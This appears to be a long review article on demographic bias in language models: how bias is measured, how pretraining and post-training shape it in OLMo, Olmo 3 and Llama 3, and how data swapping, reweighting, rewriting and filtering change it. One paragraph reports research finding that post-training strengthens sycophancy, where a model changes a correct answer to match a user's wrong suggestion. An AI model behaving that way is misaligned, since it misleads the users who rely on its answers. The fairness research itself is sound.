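distance = ½ × (|men's share − 0.5| + |women's share − 0.5|)

Suppose 76% of the gendered words near "plumber" are male and 24% are female. Both shares are 0.26 from 0.5, so the distance is 0.26. An even split scores 0, and an occupation whose gendered words are all male or all female scores 0.5. The even split is a reference point and doesn't settle whether a fair model should match the workforce instead.

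Bias amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than the data it learned from. The usual calculation is

amplification = women's share in the output − women's share in the corpus

If women are 30% of the plumbers in the corpus and 24% of those in the output, the difference is −6 points, and the model has made an existing skew worse. A fall from 80% to 74% among nurses is also −6 points, but it brings nursing closer to an even split. The distance from an even split is 0.26 whether 76% of the plumbers are men or women, so it does not show which gender is overrepresented. A study that reports an average of only one of these measures can therefore mislead readers.

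### OLMo 7B and its corpus

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) applied both formulas to OLMo 7B, an early model in the family, and to Dolma, its pretraining corpus of about 3 trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

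They then had three versions of the model write about the same occupations: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the finished assistant, which had also been trained on preferences. Using 23 prompts, four sampling settings and 50 responses for each combination, they generated over 3 million texts. They kept only texts whose gendered words were all male or all female.

| | Corpus | Base model | After fine-tuning | Finished assistant |
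|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from an even split | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Women's share compared with the corpus, all occupations | – | −8.5 points | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Architecture and engineering | – | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Life and social science | – | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Construction | – | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | – | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

The base model followed the corpus closely but wrote about women somewhat less often than the corpus did. Part of that gap may come from how gender was counted. A sentence such as "The plumber handed her the bill" adds a female word to the corpus count even if the plumber is a man, whereas a generated text that later called the plumber "he" would be excluded for containing both genders. The corpus may therefore have fewer female plumbers than the count suggests, in which case the model amplified the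 skew by less than 8.5 points.

The Dolma corpus and the finished assistant have the same average distance from an even gender split, 0.25, but in most occupations Dolma has too few women and the assistant has too many. The average distance therefore hides the effect of post-training, which raised women's share by 27 points over the corpus. The increase was very uneven. The assistant portrayed engineers and scientists as women far more often than the corpus did, but builders and repairers mostly remained men, so the stereotype of manual work as men's work survived.

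The post-training data offers a partial explanation. In the example answers, 39% of the gendered words near occupations were female, a better balance than in Dolma. In the preference data, both sets of answers leaned towards men, the preferred ones by 12.8% on average and the rejected ones by 20.4%. Preference training works on the difference between the two, which favoured women. Thaler and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the rise, though they did not retrain the model on other preferences to check.

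Some of the change from the base model to the two later versions may be due to the wording of the prompts. A base model can't follow instructions, so it received unfinished sentences such as "On a typical day, the carpenter", while the later versions received requests to describe a carpenter. The study's best evidence that post-training can change who appears in a model's writing comes from comparing the two later versions, which received identical prompts. Women's share rose by almost 17 points between them.

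### Olmo 3 and a shift without an obvious source

Gadhia and colleagues repeated the exercise on Olmo 3, a much newer model. They chose 15 occupations and collected 19,200 short narratives from four checkpoints, or saved versions, of the model. These were the base model and the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and training on rewards. For half of the narratives, the prompt stated the character's gender, and for the rest it left the gender to the model. A classifier then labelled the character in each narrative as a man or a woman. When the prompt had stated the gender, the label matched it 90.5% of the time.

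When the model could choose, the odds of a female character (the chance of a woman divided by the chance of a man) were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after rewards. If the base model wrote about women half the time for an occupation, these increases would raise that share to about 70%, 73% and 76%. The margins of error overlap heavily, so the later increases may be due to chance. Nearly all of the clear change happened at fine-tuning, when the prompts also changed, as in the earlier study.

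The example answers don't seem to explain the bias. They and their prompts contain 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male ones, a surplus of 7.7%. A model that copied this ratio would have odds of about 1.08 to 1. Mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly about men, which should have pushed the model toward men.

The differences between occupations again persisted. Across the four checkpoints, the odds that a secretary was a woman were 8.21 times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were 0.006 times those for an artist. If half of the artists were women, about 89% of the secretaries and fewer than 1% of the carpenters would be women.

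Post-training also left stories about women less varied in content than stories about men. In the base model, women's stories had been slightly more varied, but fine-tuning increased the variety of men's stories by 0.99 standard deviations and of women's by only 0.27. Counting how many women appeared in the stories would not have revealed this change.

The OLMo 7B base model wrote about too few women, but the Olmo 3 base model assumed that characters were women more often than US employment figures would suggest, for nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers first considered. The prompts for the two models differed. Gadhia and colleagues examined only the fine-tuning data, so they can't say whether Olmo 3's pretraining corpus also leans towards women. Text written by chatbots may be one reason for the model's lean. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and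 Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that the developers of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. When developers do this, habits that one model learned in post-training can enter the next model's corpus.

### What a word count leaves out

The 7.7% surplus doesn't rule out the data as a cause of the shift in Olmo 3, because the count covered pronouns, titles and words such as "mother" and "king", but no first names. Models also infer gender from names. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, examined four open models and found that their internal representations of 470 first names matched how often American women and men have those names. If the example answers contained many stories about engineers called Maya, they could teach the model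 to write about female engineers without adding much to the count.

The count of occupations has a more serious gap. Gadhia and colleagues ran their classifier only on the user's text in each example, but fine-tuning teaches the model to write the answers. A user might ask about a male mechanic in one example and for a profile of any engineer in the next. The model learns to write the profile, but the count omits the gender of the engineer described in it.

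The gender a model infers can also depend on words that aren't about gender. *Guilt by Association* (2026) gave nine models a sentence mentioning a stereotyped concept and asked for the likely gender of the person in it. Even when the person wasn't actively involved with the concept, female-associated concepts raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. The experiment changed prompts, not training data, but it shows that a list of pronouns would omit a lot of gender information.

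Models also generalise beyond how often each term appears with each gender in their training data. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) tests speech translation systems trained on mostly masculine data. The systems learned the overall masculine bias, but none closely followed the gender that each term most often had in the data. A model may likewise learn from a modest number of examples that characters are usually women, and apply this to occupations the examples never mention.

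All of these explanations still involve data, but the Olmo 3 result rules out the simpler idea that a developer can predict an assistant's output by counting gendered words in its example answers.

### Associations that outlast post-training

The largest study of the whole training process reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints, mostly with sentence pairs. Bias appeared very early and then barely changed. These are the scores of OLMo 2 1B on a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, where higher means more stereotyped:

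| | Untrained | After 7% of pretraining | End of pretraining | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 56.9% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Race | 52.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 56.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 28.0% | 43.0% | 44.1% | 40.9% |
| All pairs | 46.1% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 59.7% |

The researchers also checked whether the scores reflected the corpus. For each pair, they calculated how much more often than chance the group and the stereotyped word, such as "Italy" and "lazy", occurred within 40 words of each other. They compared this with the result for the group and the opposite word, such as "Italy" and "diligent". The model tended to prefer the stereotype where the corpus association was stronger, even after the researchers adjusted for word frequency. The correlation was absent before training and statistically significant from step 2,000 of almost 2 million. It also appeared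 in Pythia 1B, a model that another developer trained on a different corpus.

The first column of the table shows a problem with the test. The untrained model had learned no stereotypes, but it preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 28% of the pairs about sexual orientation, presumably for a mechanical reason such as the length of words like "heterosexual". A score of 41% after training therefore does not mean that the model favours gay people. The rise from 28% to 41% is more informative and suggests that the model learned some of these stereotypes, though the estimate is rough because there were only 93 pairs.

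Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. That goes further than their evidence, because sentence-pair scores are a weak guide to what an assistant writes, and Thaler's group found a large change in what the assistant wrote. The results are compatible if post-training changes what a model writes but leaves most of the associations from pretraining in place. Another of Yahia's experiments supports this reading. The researchers scrambled a model's internal representation of the words for a group, which weakened its preference for stereotypes, and then restored the preference by inserting internal activity recorded from another version of the same model. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, the base model's activity worked in the assistant about as well as the assistant's own, and the assistant's activity worked about as well in the base model as the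 base model's own.

### Race and colour in Llama 3

If the associations remain after post-training, they may reappear whenever a prompt doesn't trigger the behaviour that post-training taught. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested this for race by comparing the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. To measure explicit bias, some prompts asked how far the model agreed that black was related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". To measure implicit bias, others listed the words and let the model pair them.

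Explicit bias fell from 49.6% of responses in the base model to 8.1% in the finished one. Implicit bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random pairing would give 50%. Sun and colleagues propose that the finished model no longer represents "black" and "white" as races when the context is ambiguous, so what it learned about avoiding racial stereotypes is not applied. Using the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the internal activity at those two words into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activity from the finished model pushed the answer towards colour, while activity from the base model favoured neither strongly.

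Whether this amounts to more racial bias is debatable. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, but English associates the colour black with bad things in many phrases unrelated to people. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the finished model gave the negative word to the Black name only 38.5% of the time, less than chance. The experiment suggests that post-training suppresses a stereotype where race is obvious but leaves the underlying association available elsewhere, not that it made Llama 3 more prejudiced against Black people in general. Hofmann's results on dialect fit this pattern, since models were positive about African Americans when the group was named but negative about writers of African American English.

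The researchers also tested their explanation by writing 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white received an answer about race, and fine-tuning the 8B model on them. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, and explicit bias also fell. But when they fine-tuned all of the model's layers, it failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. Restricting the training to the early layers reduced this to 3.7%. So a small amount of post-training data can change the behaviour in either direction, at least on word-pairing tasks, though this fine-tuning also made the model somewhat less useful.

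### How much of the premise survives

The correlation between a corpus and a model's bias is stronger evidence of causation than correlations usually are, because a base model learns about plumbers only from its corpus. But the correlation doesn't show which part of the corpus matters. Sentences that put "he" near "plumber" probably also differ from other sentences in their names and topics, so a developer who changed only the pronouns might leave most of the association intact. The direct test is to edit the text and train again, which is affordable with very small models like those in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026).

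*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) provides some causal evidence that pretraining affects bias more than fine-tuning does. The study took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each separately on its own example answers and on the other's. The resulting models had more similar biases when they shared the same pretraining than when they shared the same examples. But most of the 32 biases in the study were errors of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The two pretrained models also differ in design as well as in data, so the result can't be attributed to the pretraining data alone.

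Other biases do originate in post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* examines the tendency to change an answer because of a cue in the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. Base models almost never did this, and post-training made the internal signal behind it three to five times as strong. These biases aren't about demographic groups, but they show that developers can't assume every fault in an assistant was already in the base model.

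Another objection is that the evidence on what models write comes from a single model family. Yahia's group found similar patterns in Pythia and in 25 models trained on different mixtures of text, but only for sentence pairs, and none of their models had more than 13 billion parameters. For commercial chatbots, the nearest evidence is OpenAI's finding that the last part of post-training cut gender stereotyping to about a fifth of its previous level. This is consistent with post-training mattering a great deal, but it reveals little about where the stereotypes came from. None of these studies traces the missing gay couples in chatbot stories to a corpus.

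Defenders of the premise can also reply, correctly, that preference data is data. Counting it as data makes the premise more useful to a developer, who can curate preferences far more easily than 3 trillion tokens. It also makes the premise close to a truism, since almost everything a model does then comes from data of some kind. The main exception is behavior learned from rewards, which depends on a scoring rule.

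An assistant does not always reproduce the proportions in its corpus. OLMo 7B learned from text with too few women and became an assistant that wrote about too many. The evidence is good for gender, and reasonably good for race, that pretraining supplies the associations and post-training has a large influence on when and how strongly they appear. Developers can probably increase the number of women in a model's stories with post-training data alone, because this happened in both OLMo models, apparently without anyone aiming for it. Making a carpenter as likely to be a woman as an artist is harder, and ordinary post-training did not come close in either model.

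## Balancing and rewriting the text before a model is trained

If a base model gets its associations from its corpus, the most direct remedy is to change the corpus before training. Researchers have tried this mostly for gender, because English marks gender with a small set of common words that a program can find and replace.

### Swapping gendered words

The standard method is counterfactual data augmentation, which Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) set out in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. In its simplest form it has five steps:

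1. Write a list of word pairs, such as he/she, son/daughter and actor/actress.
2. Search the corpus for sentences that contain a listed word.
3. Copy each of these sentences, and replace every listed word in the copy with its partner.
4. Add the copies to the corpus and keep the originals.
5. Train the model on the enlarged corpus.

A corpus might have ten sentences such as "The doctor said he was running late", eight with "he" and two with "she". Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped would produce ten of each. A model that matches the frequencies in its training text would give "she" a probability of 20% before the copies are added (counting only the two pronouns) and 50% afterwards. Copying every sentence always produces an even split, so a developer who wanted to match the proportions of men and women in the workforce would have to add only some of the copies.

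Lu's group tried the method on a small language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They compared the probabilities the model gave to each occupation after "He is a" and after "She is a". The average gap fell by 85%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Part of this drop was to be expected, because the test used the same kind of swap as the training data.

Copying makes the corpus larger, which lengthens training, and gives it odd statistics, such as nearly every word occurring an even number of times. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) therefore keeps only one version of each document and swaps the gendered words in half of them, chosen at random. On average, the ten doctors still come out as five men and five women.

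Swapping was meant for the text a model first learns from. Developers can also use swapped text to correct a model they have already trained, as Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) did in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*.

### What the swap leaves behind

Copying each sentence and swapping the listed gendered words, such as "he" and "she", breaks the link between those words and the words around them. If six of the eight male doctors are described as "brilliant" and both female doctors as "caring", each adjective appears equally often with "he" and "she" after the swap. But unlisted words can also indicate gender. The copy of a sentence about one of the women might read "The caring doctor, back from maternity leave, said he was running late". "Caring" still appears with "maternity leave", so a user who mentions her leave but not her sex may get the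 same stereotype.

In the careful version of their method, Lu's group left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person, so that a sentence about Queen Elizabeth would not gain a copy about King Elizabeth. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that this exception can strengthen a bias. Suppose a text has one sentence each about ten doctors, and it names the eight men but not the two women. The program duplicates the men's sentences unchanged, which makes 16 with "he". It keeps the two sentences with "she" and adds a "he" copy of each, so women's share of the sentences falls from 20% to 10%.

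Their solution was to swap the names as well. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from US records and paired male and female names that were about equally common and equally specific to one gender. In tests on word embeddings, the average bias score was 0.95 with this method and 1.39 with the best version that left names alone, where 0 means no bias. They also checked whether words that had leaned towards one gender still clustered together, as "football" and "business" might. Swapping names made these clusters about half as distinct, while swapping without names had left them largely intact.

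In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), Webster, Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in a full language model. They pretrained BERT Large, a Google model with 334 million parameters, on swapped text, then had it complete sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college" and counted the completions that depended on gender. When the sentences began with a gendered noun, such as "the poetess", the average count per template fell from 1.0 to 0.1. When they began with a first name, it fell only from 3.4 to 3.1. A measure of gender bias in identifying people's professions from real online biographies did not improve (it went from 0.29 to 0.32, within the margin of error). The two weaker results matter more because chatbot users are more likely to reveal their gender through a name or a life story than through a word like "poetess".

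### Errors of grammar and fact

Some errors are grammatical, because "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him". *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) shows a tool turning "kiss her friends cheek" into "kiss him friends cheek". Software that labels parts of speech can prevent most of these mistakes. Errors from a bad word list are harder to repair afterwards. Lu's list pairs "governor" with "matron", so a report about a state governor vetoing a bill would gain a copy in which a matron vetoes it.

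Languages with more grammatical gender need more changes per sentence, as *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) notes. In Spanish, "la médica cansada" (the tired doctor) becomes "el médico cansado", with a different article, noun and adjective.

Errors of fact are more serious. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a swap that produces "he has hot flashes because of menopause". That sentence is odd enough to do little harm, but a swap also turns true statements about groups into false ones. The enlarged corpus would contain the false claim that regulators halved the zolpidem dose for men as often as the true claim that they halved it for women, and the false claim that most nurses are men as often as the true claim that most are women.

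Narayanan's objection that debiasing harms meaning is therefore strong against this method, which treats a fact about women in general the same way as an assumption about one woman. A developer could exempt medical texts and statistics from the swap, but would need a reliable way to find them among trillions of tokens.

### Couples, sexual orientation and race

Swapping every gendered word does not raise the proportion of same-sex couples in a corpus. Lu's list includes husband/wife, boyfriend/girlfriend and groom/bride, so "he kissed his wife" becomes "she kissed her husband", and the couple is still a man and a woman. Suppose a corpus has 100 passages about couples, of which 97 are about a man and a woman, two about two men and one about two women. Adding the swapped copies brings the totals to 194 about a man and a woman, three about two men and three about two women. Gay and lesbian couples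 now appear equally often, but same-sex couples still make up 3% of the total.

To raise that share, a program has to change one partner's gender and leave the other's alone, so it must work out whom each pronoun refers to. Doing this in seven of the 97 mixed passages would bring the share to 10%. The new passages would be about ordinary matters such as holidays and mortgages. This is an advantage because existing text is more likely to mention that people are gay when their sexuality is the subject.

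Swapping sexual-orientation labels works badly. Replacing "gay" with "straight" turns a man who came out to his parents as gay into one who came out as straight. There is also little to swap, since writers rarely state that anyone is straight. Words for men and women made up 3.1% of one small corpus used for training experiments, about 180 times the share of LGBTQ terms (0.017%).

Swapping words that refer to race has similar problems. English has no racial pronouns, and "black" and "white" are usually colours, which is why some earlier tools left them out. There are more than two racial groups, so no word has a single obvious replacement. People of different races also share names. When Qian's group asked crowdworkers to make a man called Malcolm African American, some changed the name and others kept it, presumably because Malcolm might already be Black. Swaps can also falsify history,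 as when a sentence about laws that kept Black Americans from voting gains a copy about laws that kept white Americans from voting. Finally, swapping words can't turn standard English into a dialect, although some of the clearest unfairness to users involves dialect.

### Reweighting and oversampling

A developer can instead leave the sentences as they are and change how much each one counts. Reweighting multiplies the training penalty for a sentence by a chosen number. If the two sentences about female doctors have a weight of 4 and the eight about men a weight of 1, each group has a total weight of 8, and the model learns an even split. Oversampling does the same by showing the model each of the two sentences four times.

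Both methods use only text that people wrote, so they avoid creating odd sentences about menopausal men or vetoing matrons. They also work for any group whose text a program can find. In the example with 100 couples, giving the three passages about same-sex couples a weight of about 3.6 would raise their share to 10%. Giving extra weight to writing in African American English could also help with dialect bias.

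But the extra weight applies to everything in the passage. If both female doctors are shown only worrying about their children, that worry appears four times as often in training. If most of the passages about gay teenagers are about homelessness, reweighting makes gay characters more common but also strengthens the stereotype. Large weights also rely on repeating a small amount of text. In the earlier example, with 800 passages about women and 9,200 about men in an occupation, each passage about a woman would need a weight of 11.5 for equal shares, and a model trained on the same passages that often may start to memorise them. None of the retraining experiments below tested reweighting by group, so its effect on a model's bias is mostly inferred.

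### Rewriting with a model

Qian and colleagues replaced the word swap with a rewriting model, an approach they call perturbation augmentation. They paid 524 crowdworkers to produce 98,583 rewritten passages, each changing the gender, race or age of someone in the text, and trained a model on these examples. The model receives a passage, a word in it that marks someone's group, and a new group. It outputs the passage with that person's name, pronouns and other details changed to match the new group.

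In one example, the model was told to make Queen Victoria a man. It wrote about King Victor and correctly changed Victoria's pronouns throughout a long paragraph, but left Prince Albert a man, so the text discusses the role Albert would have to play "as his husband". The passage is historically false, but it describes a same-sex couple. Rewriting one person at a time can therefore turn an opposite-sex couple into a same-sex one, which swapping everyone's gender cannot, although here it happened by accident. The method has no setting for sexual orientation, and Qian's group did not measure its effect on how models portray gay people.

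The researchers ran the rewriting model over the training corpus of RoBERTa, an older model related to BERT. In each stretch of 256 tokens, a program randomly picked one word and a new group for it, always different from the old one. The gender options were man, woman, and non-binary or unspecified. If each of the ten doctor sentences went through this procedure separately, the result would average one "he", four "she" and five "they", which reverses the imbalance instead of removing it. The effect on real text is weaker because a 256-token stretch often mentions several people and the program changes only one of them.

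They then trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the rewritten text and compared it with RoBERTa. HolisticBias, one of their tests, measures how often changing the description of a person in a sentence significantly changes the sentence's probability, so a lower score is better. On CrowS-Pairs, the ideal score is 50%.

| Test | 16 GB of text: RoBERTa / FairBERTa | 160 GB of text: RoBERTa / FairBERTa |
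|---|---|---|
| Gender, HolisticBias | 36.1% / 19.9% | 40.6% / 35.7% |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 52.3% / 51.9% | 55.0% / 51.5% |
| Race, HolisticBias | 27.3% / 23.8% | 28.4% / 27.6% |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 55.0% / 55.0% | 53.9% / 57.6% |

Rewriting the text reduced gender bias on both tests but did little for racial bias, and may have made it worse with 160 GB of text. The 160 GB comparison is less reliable than the other because it used the original RoBERTa release, not a model Qian's group had trained under matching conditions. FairBERTa was about as accurate as RoBERTa on standard language tasks, with average scores within 0.4 points.

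Like swapping, the method weakens every association with a group, including true and harmless ones. It also takes much more computing than swapping. Qian's group rejected one design for the rewriting model because it was 16 times slower, even though it scored slightly better on some measures.

### Retraining small models from scratch

Pretraining even BERT, a small model by current standards, takes over 500 hours of graphics-processor time, so few researchers can repeat it for every change to the text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Filip Trhlik, Andrew Caines and Paula Buttery reduced this to about 30 hours by using a BERT-like model and a corpus of 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. The corpus includes speech to children, children's books, film subtitles and Wikipedia. Words for men appear in it twice as often as words for women.

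Researchers trained a model on each of six altered versions of a corpus, two of which were controls, and compared each resulting model with one trained on the original. The bias score is the average of a model's scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

| Change to the corpus | Bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Added a gender-swapped copy of each sentence with a gendered word | Clearly lower | Slower to develop, nearly normal by the end |
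| Control: duplicated the same number of random sentences | Slightly lower | About the same loss as with swapping |
| Had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite toxic sentences politely | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Deleted toxic sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly worse |
| Control: deleted the same number of non-toxic sentences | A smaller fall than from deleting toxic ones | Slightly worse |
| Rewrote people's gender or race with Qian's model | Lower than with swapping | Slightly better |

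The controls make this study more informative than most. Swapping enlarged the corpus by about 59%, but every model trained for 140,000 steps, so the model with the swapped corpus went through its text about 12.6 times instead of 20. Less repetition might have reduced bias by itself. The random duplicates reduced repetition equally but lowered bias only slightly, so most of the improvement came from balancing men and women. Swapping also gave consistent results across four runs with different random starting points.

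More surprisingly, deleting the 3.39% of sentences that classifiers labelled toxic or hateful reduced bias more than rewriting them with Llama did. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have introduced its own biases. Another explanation is that their prompt told Llama to keep the meaning of each sentence, so it could turn an insult based on a stereotype into a polite statement of the same stereotype.

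The control shows that having less text did not alone cause the drop in bias. It doesn't fully establish that toxicity was the cause, because toxic sentences probably mention race, gender and religion more often than random ones. A model trained on less text about a group may score closer to neutral because it has learned less about that group. A better control would delete an equal number of non-toxic sentences that mention the same groups.

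The success of Qian's rewriting model came mostly from changes to gender. The model altered 84.9% of the passages, but only 5.9% by race. About a third of the gender changes made the person non-binary or left their gender unstated. Rewriting may therefore have beaten swapping partly because it removed information about gender, which swapping never does. The single bias score does not show which groups benefited.

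The models fill in hidden words and can't hold a conversation or write a story, so the researchers could test them only with sentence pairs, which predict a chatbot's behaviour poorly. All the tests were in English. The paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between how the small model and BERT respond to other debiasing methods, as evidence that the small model is a good stand-in. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from a handful of methods and a technique that looks for the combination of measures on which two models agree best. The researchers recommend using small models to find promising methods, which others should then check on larger ones.

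### Tests on larger models

The closest tests on larger models change the text for only part of training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built *Pythia*, a family of models whose data and training order are public, partly to make such experiments possible. They took saved versions of four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 7% of training on the same text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones.

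Stereotyping fell in all four models on WinoBias, a test in which a model picks which of two workers a pronoun refers to. The largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. This overshoot is unsurprising because the researchers replaced pronouns in one direction instead of balancing them, but it shows that the last 7% of the text can outweigh the first 93% on such a test.

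Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a more targeted change near the start of training. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and edited only documents that mentioned an occupation for which the model had shown bias. In one experiment they changed "he" to "she" in documents about male-dominated jobs, and in another they changed "she" to "he" in documents about female-dominated jobs. The gap on WinoBias narrowed for both models in both experiments.

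They repeated every run three times, including those on the unedited text, because even identical runs gave slightly different results. But they trained the models on the edited text only very briefly. For the smaller model, this was 500 steps out of almost 2 million in its full training. They tested the models immediately afterwards, so the effect might have faded over the remaining steps on ordinary text.

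Neither experiment included post-training, a step that greatly changed how often earlier OLMo models wrote about women. Nobody appears to have published the decisive test, which would be to pretrain two copies of a current model, one on ordinary text and one on balanced text, turn both into assistants, and compare how they treat users.

One reason is the amount of computation required. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with 7 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens of text needs about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 170,000 GPU-hours on processors that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is more than 5,000 times as much computation as one of the small Cambridge models needed, and the leading chatbots are far larger. An experiment with a control and three repeats of each version would need six training runs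 of this size.

The other obstacle is secrecy. To repeat part of a model's training, researchers need the training text in its original order, saved versions of the model, and the internal state of the training program when each version was saved. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release these for their main models, so only they could run the test on those models. They have little reason to publish a result that reflects badly on their data.

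A partial test would need much less compute. Olmo 3's second round of training used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% as many as its first. A developer could run that round twice from the same saved model, once with the original text and once with balanced text. They could then put both versions through the same post-training and count who appears in the stories each one writes.

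## Filtering text before training, and whose text the filters remove

Few developers balance their pretraining text by group, but most filter it with word lists or classifiers. They usually do this to remove pornography, abuse and spam, or to favour well-written pages, and seldom to make the data fairer. Even so, every filter changes how often each group appears in the corpus and how the remaining text portrays it.

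### How a filter selects text

The simplest filter is a word list. To make C4, a widely used corpus of web pages, Google researchers dropped every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list includes "sex", so it removes advice on safe sex along with pornography. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that blocked whole websites, 4.6 million domains in all, and scored other web addresses by the words in them.

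Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless. The best known is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which defines toxic language as rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. It estimates the probability that a text is toxic, as a score from 0 to 1. A text with a higher score is more likely to be toxic, but it isn't necessarily more abusive.

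The developer chooses a threshold and drops everything that scores above it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) applied Perspective API to C4 and found that a threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, 0.1 kept 57% and 0.05 kept 22%. Only about 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, so even the 0.2 threshold dropped about 24 documents that were probably harmless for each one that was probably toxic. Some developers accept this loss knowingly. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking websites under strict limits to reduce harmful output, and acknowledges that many of the blocked sites were harmless.

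Developers use quality classifiers to keep the web pages that most resemble text they have chosen as "good". The classifier learns to tell a sample of that text from random pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI's sample came from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers of newer filters have chosen other standards. The filter for the DCLM corpus learned from machine-written example answers and popular explanations on a Reddit forum, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that for the FineWeb-Edu corpus, a language model rated pages for educational value and a smaller model learned to predict the ratings.

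A filter reduces a group's share of the corpus when it drops more of the text about that group than of other text. Suppose a group appears in 1,000 of 100,000 documents, and a filter drops 50% of those and 10% of the rest. That leaves 500 documents about the group and 89,100 others, so the group's share falls from 1% to about 0.56%. In general, if the group's share is *p* and the filter drops a fraction *a* of its documents and *b* of the rest, the new share is

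*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

A group's share of the filtered text depends on how much of the text about it the filter keeps, compared with other text. A filter that removes 1% of the text about a group and 0.1% of other text is ten times as likely to remove a document about the group, but it lowers the group's share by less than 1%.

### What the C4 word list removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list was originally written to keep certain words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, which held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens. The average removed page was over three times as long as the average page that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

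The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into groups by topic. Only 31% of the pages were in groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics.

The list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. The team read a sample of 50 removed documents for "lesbian" and for "gay", and found that 22% and 36% respectively were inoffensive or not sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removed pages with those words were therefore sexual or offensive. The list probably weakened the link between "lesbian" and pornography, but it also removed ordinary writing about lesbians.

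The effect on dialect was larger. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. One likely reason is that some listed words are insults in one community and ordinary speech in another.

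African American English made up 0.07% of the finished corpus. Based on the removal rates, its share was only about 0.11% before the word-list filter, so most of its absence had other causes. Few web pages use the dialect, and C4's developers had already dropped any page that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. The model used to identify the dialect was built on tweets, so it may also misjudge web pages. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using word lists to filter web text. That seems right for lists that drop a whole page over one word, at least now that better classifiers take little computing power to run.

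### Effects on trained models

To test how filtering changes a model's output, Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on all of C4 and others on the three filtered versions. They gave each model harmless prompts and generated 25 continuations of each. The model trained on the full corpus produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of prompts. That share fell to 28%, 20% and 17% as the filter became stricter. Human raters also judged text from the models trained on filtered data to be less toxic.

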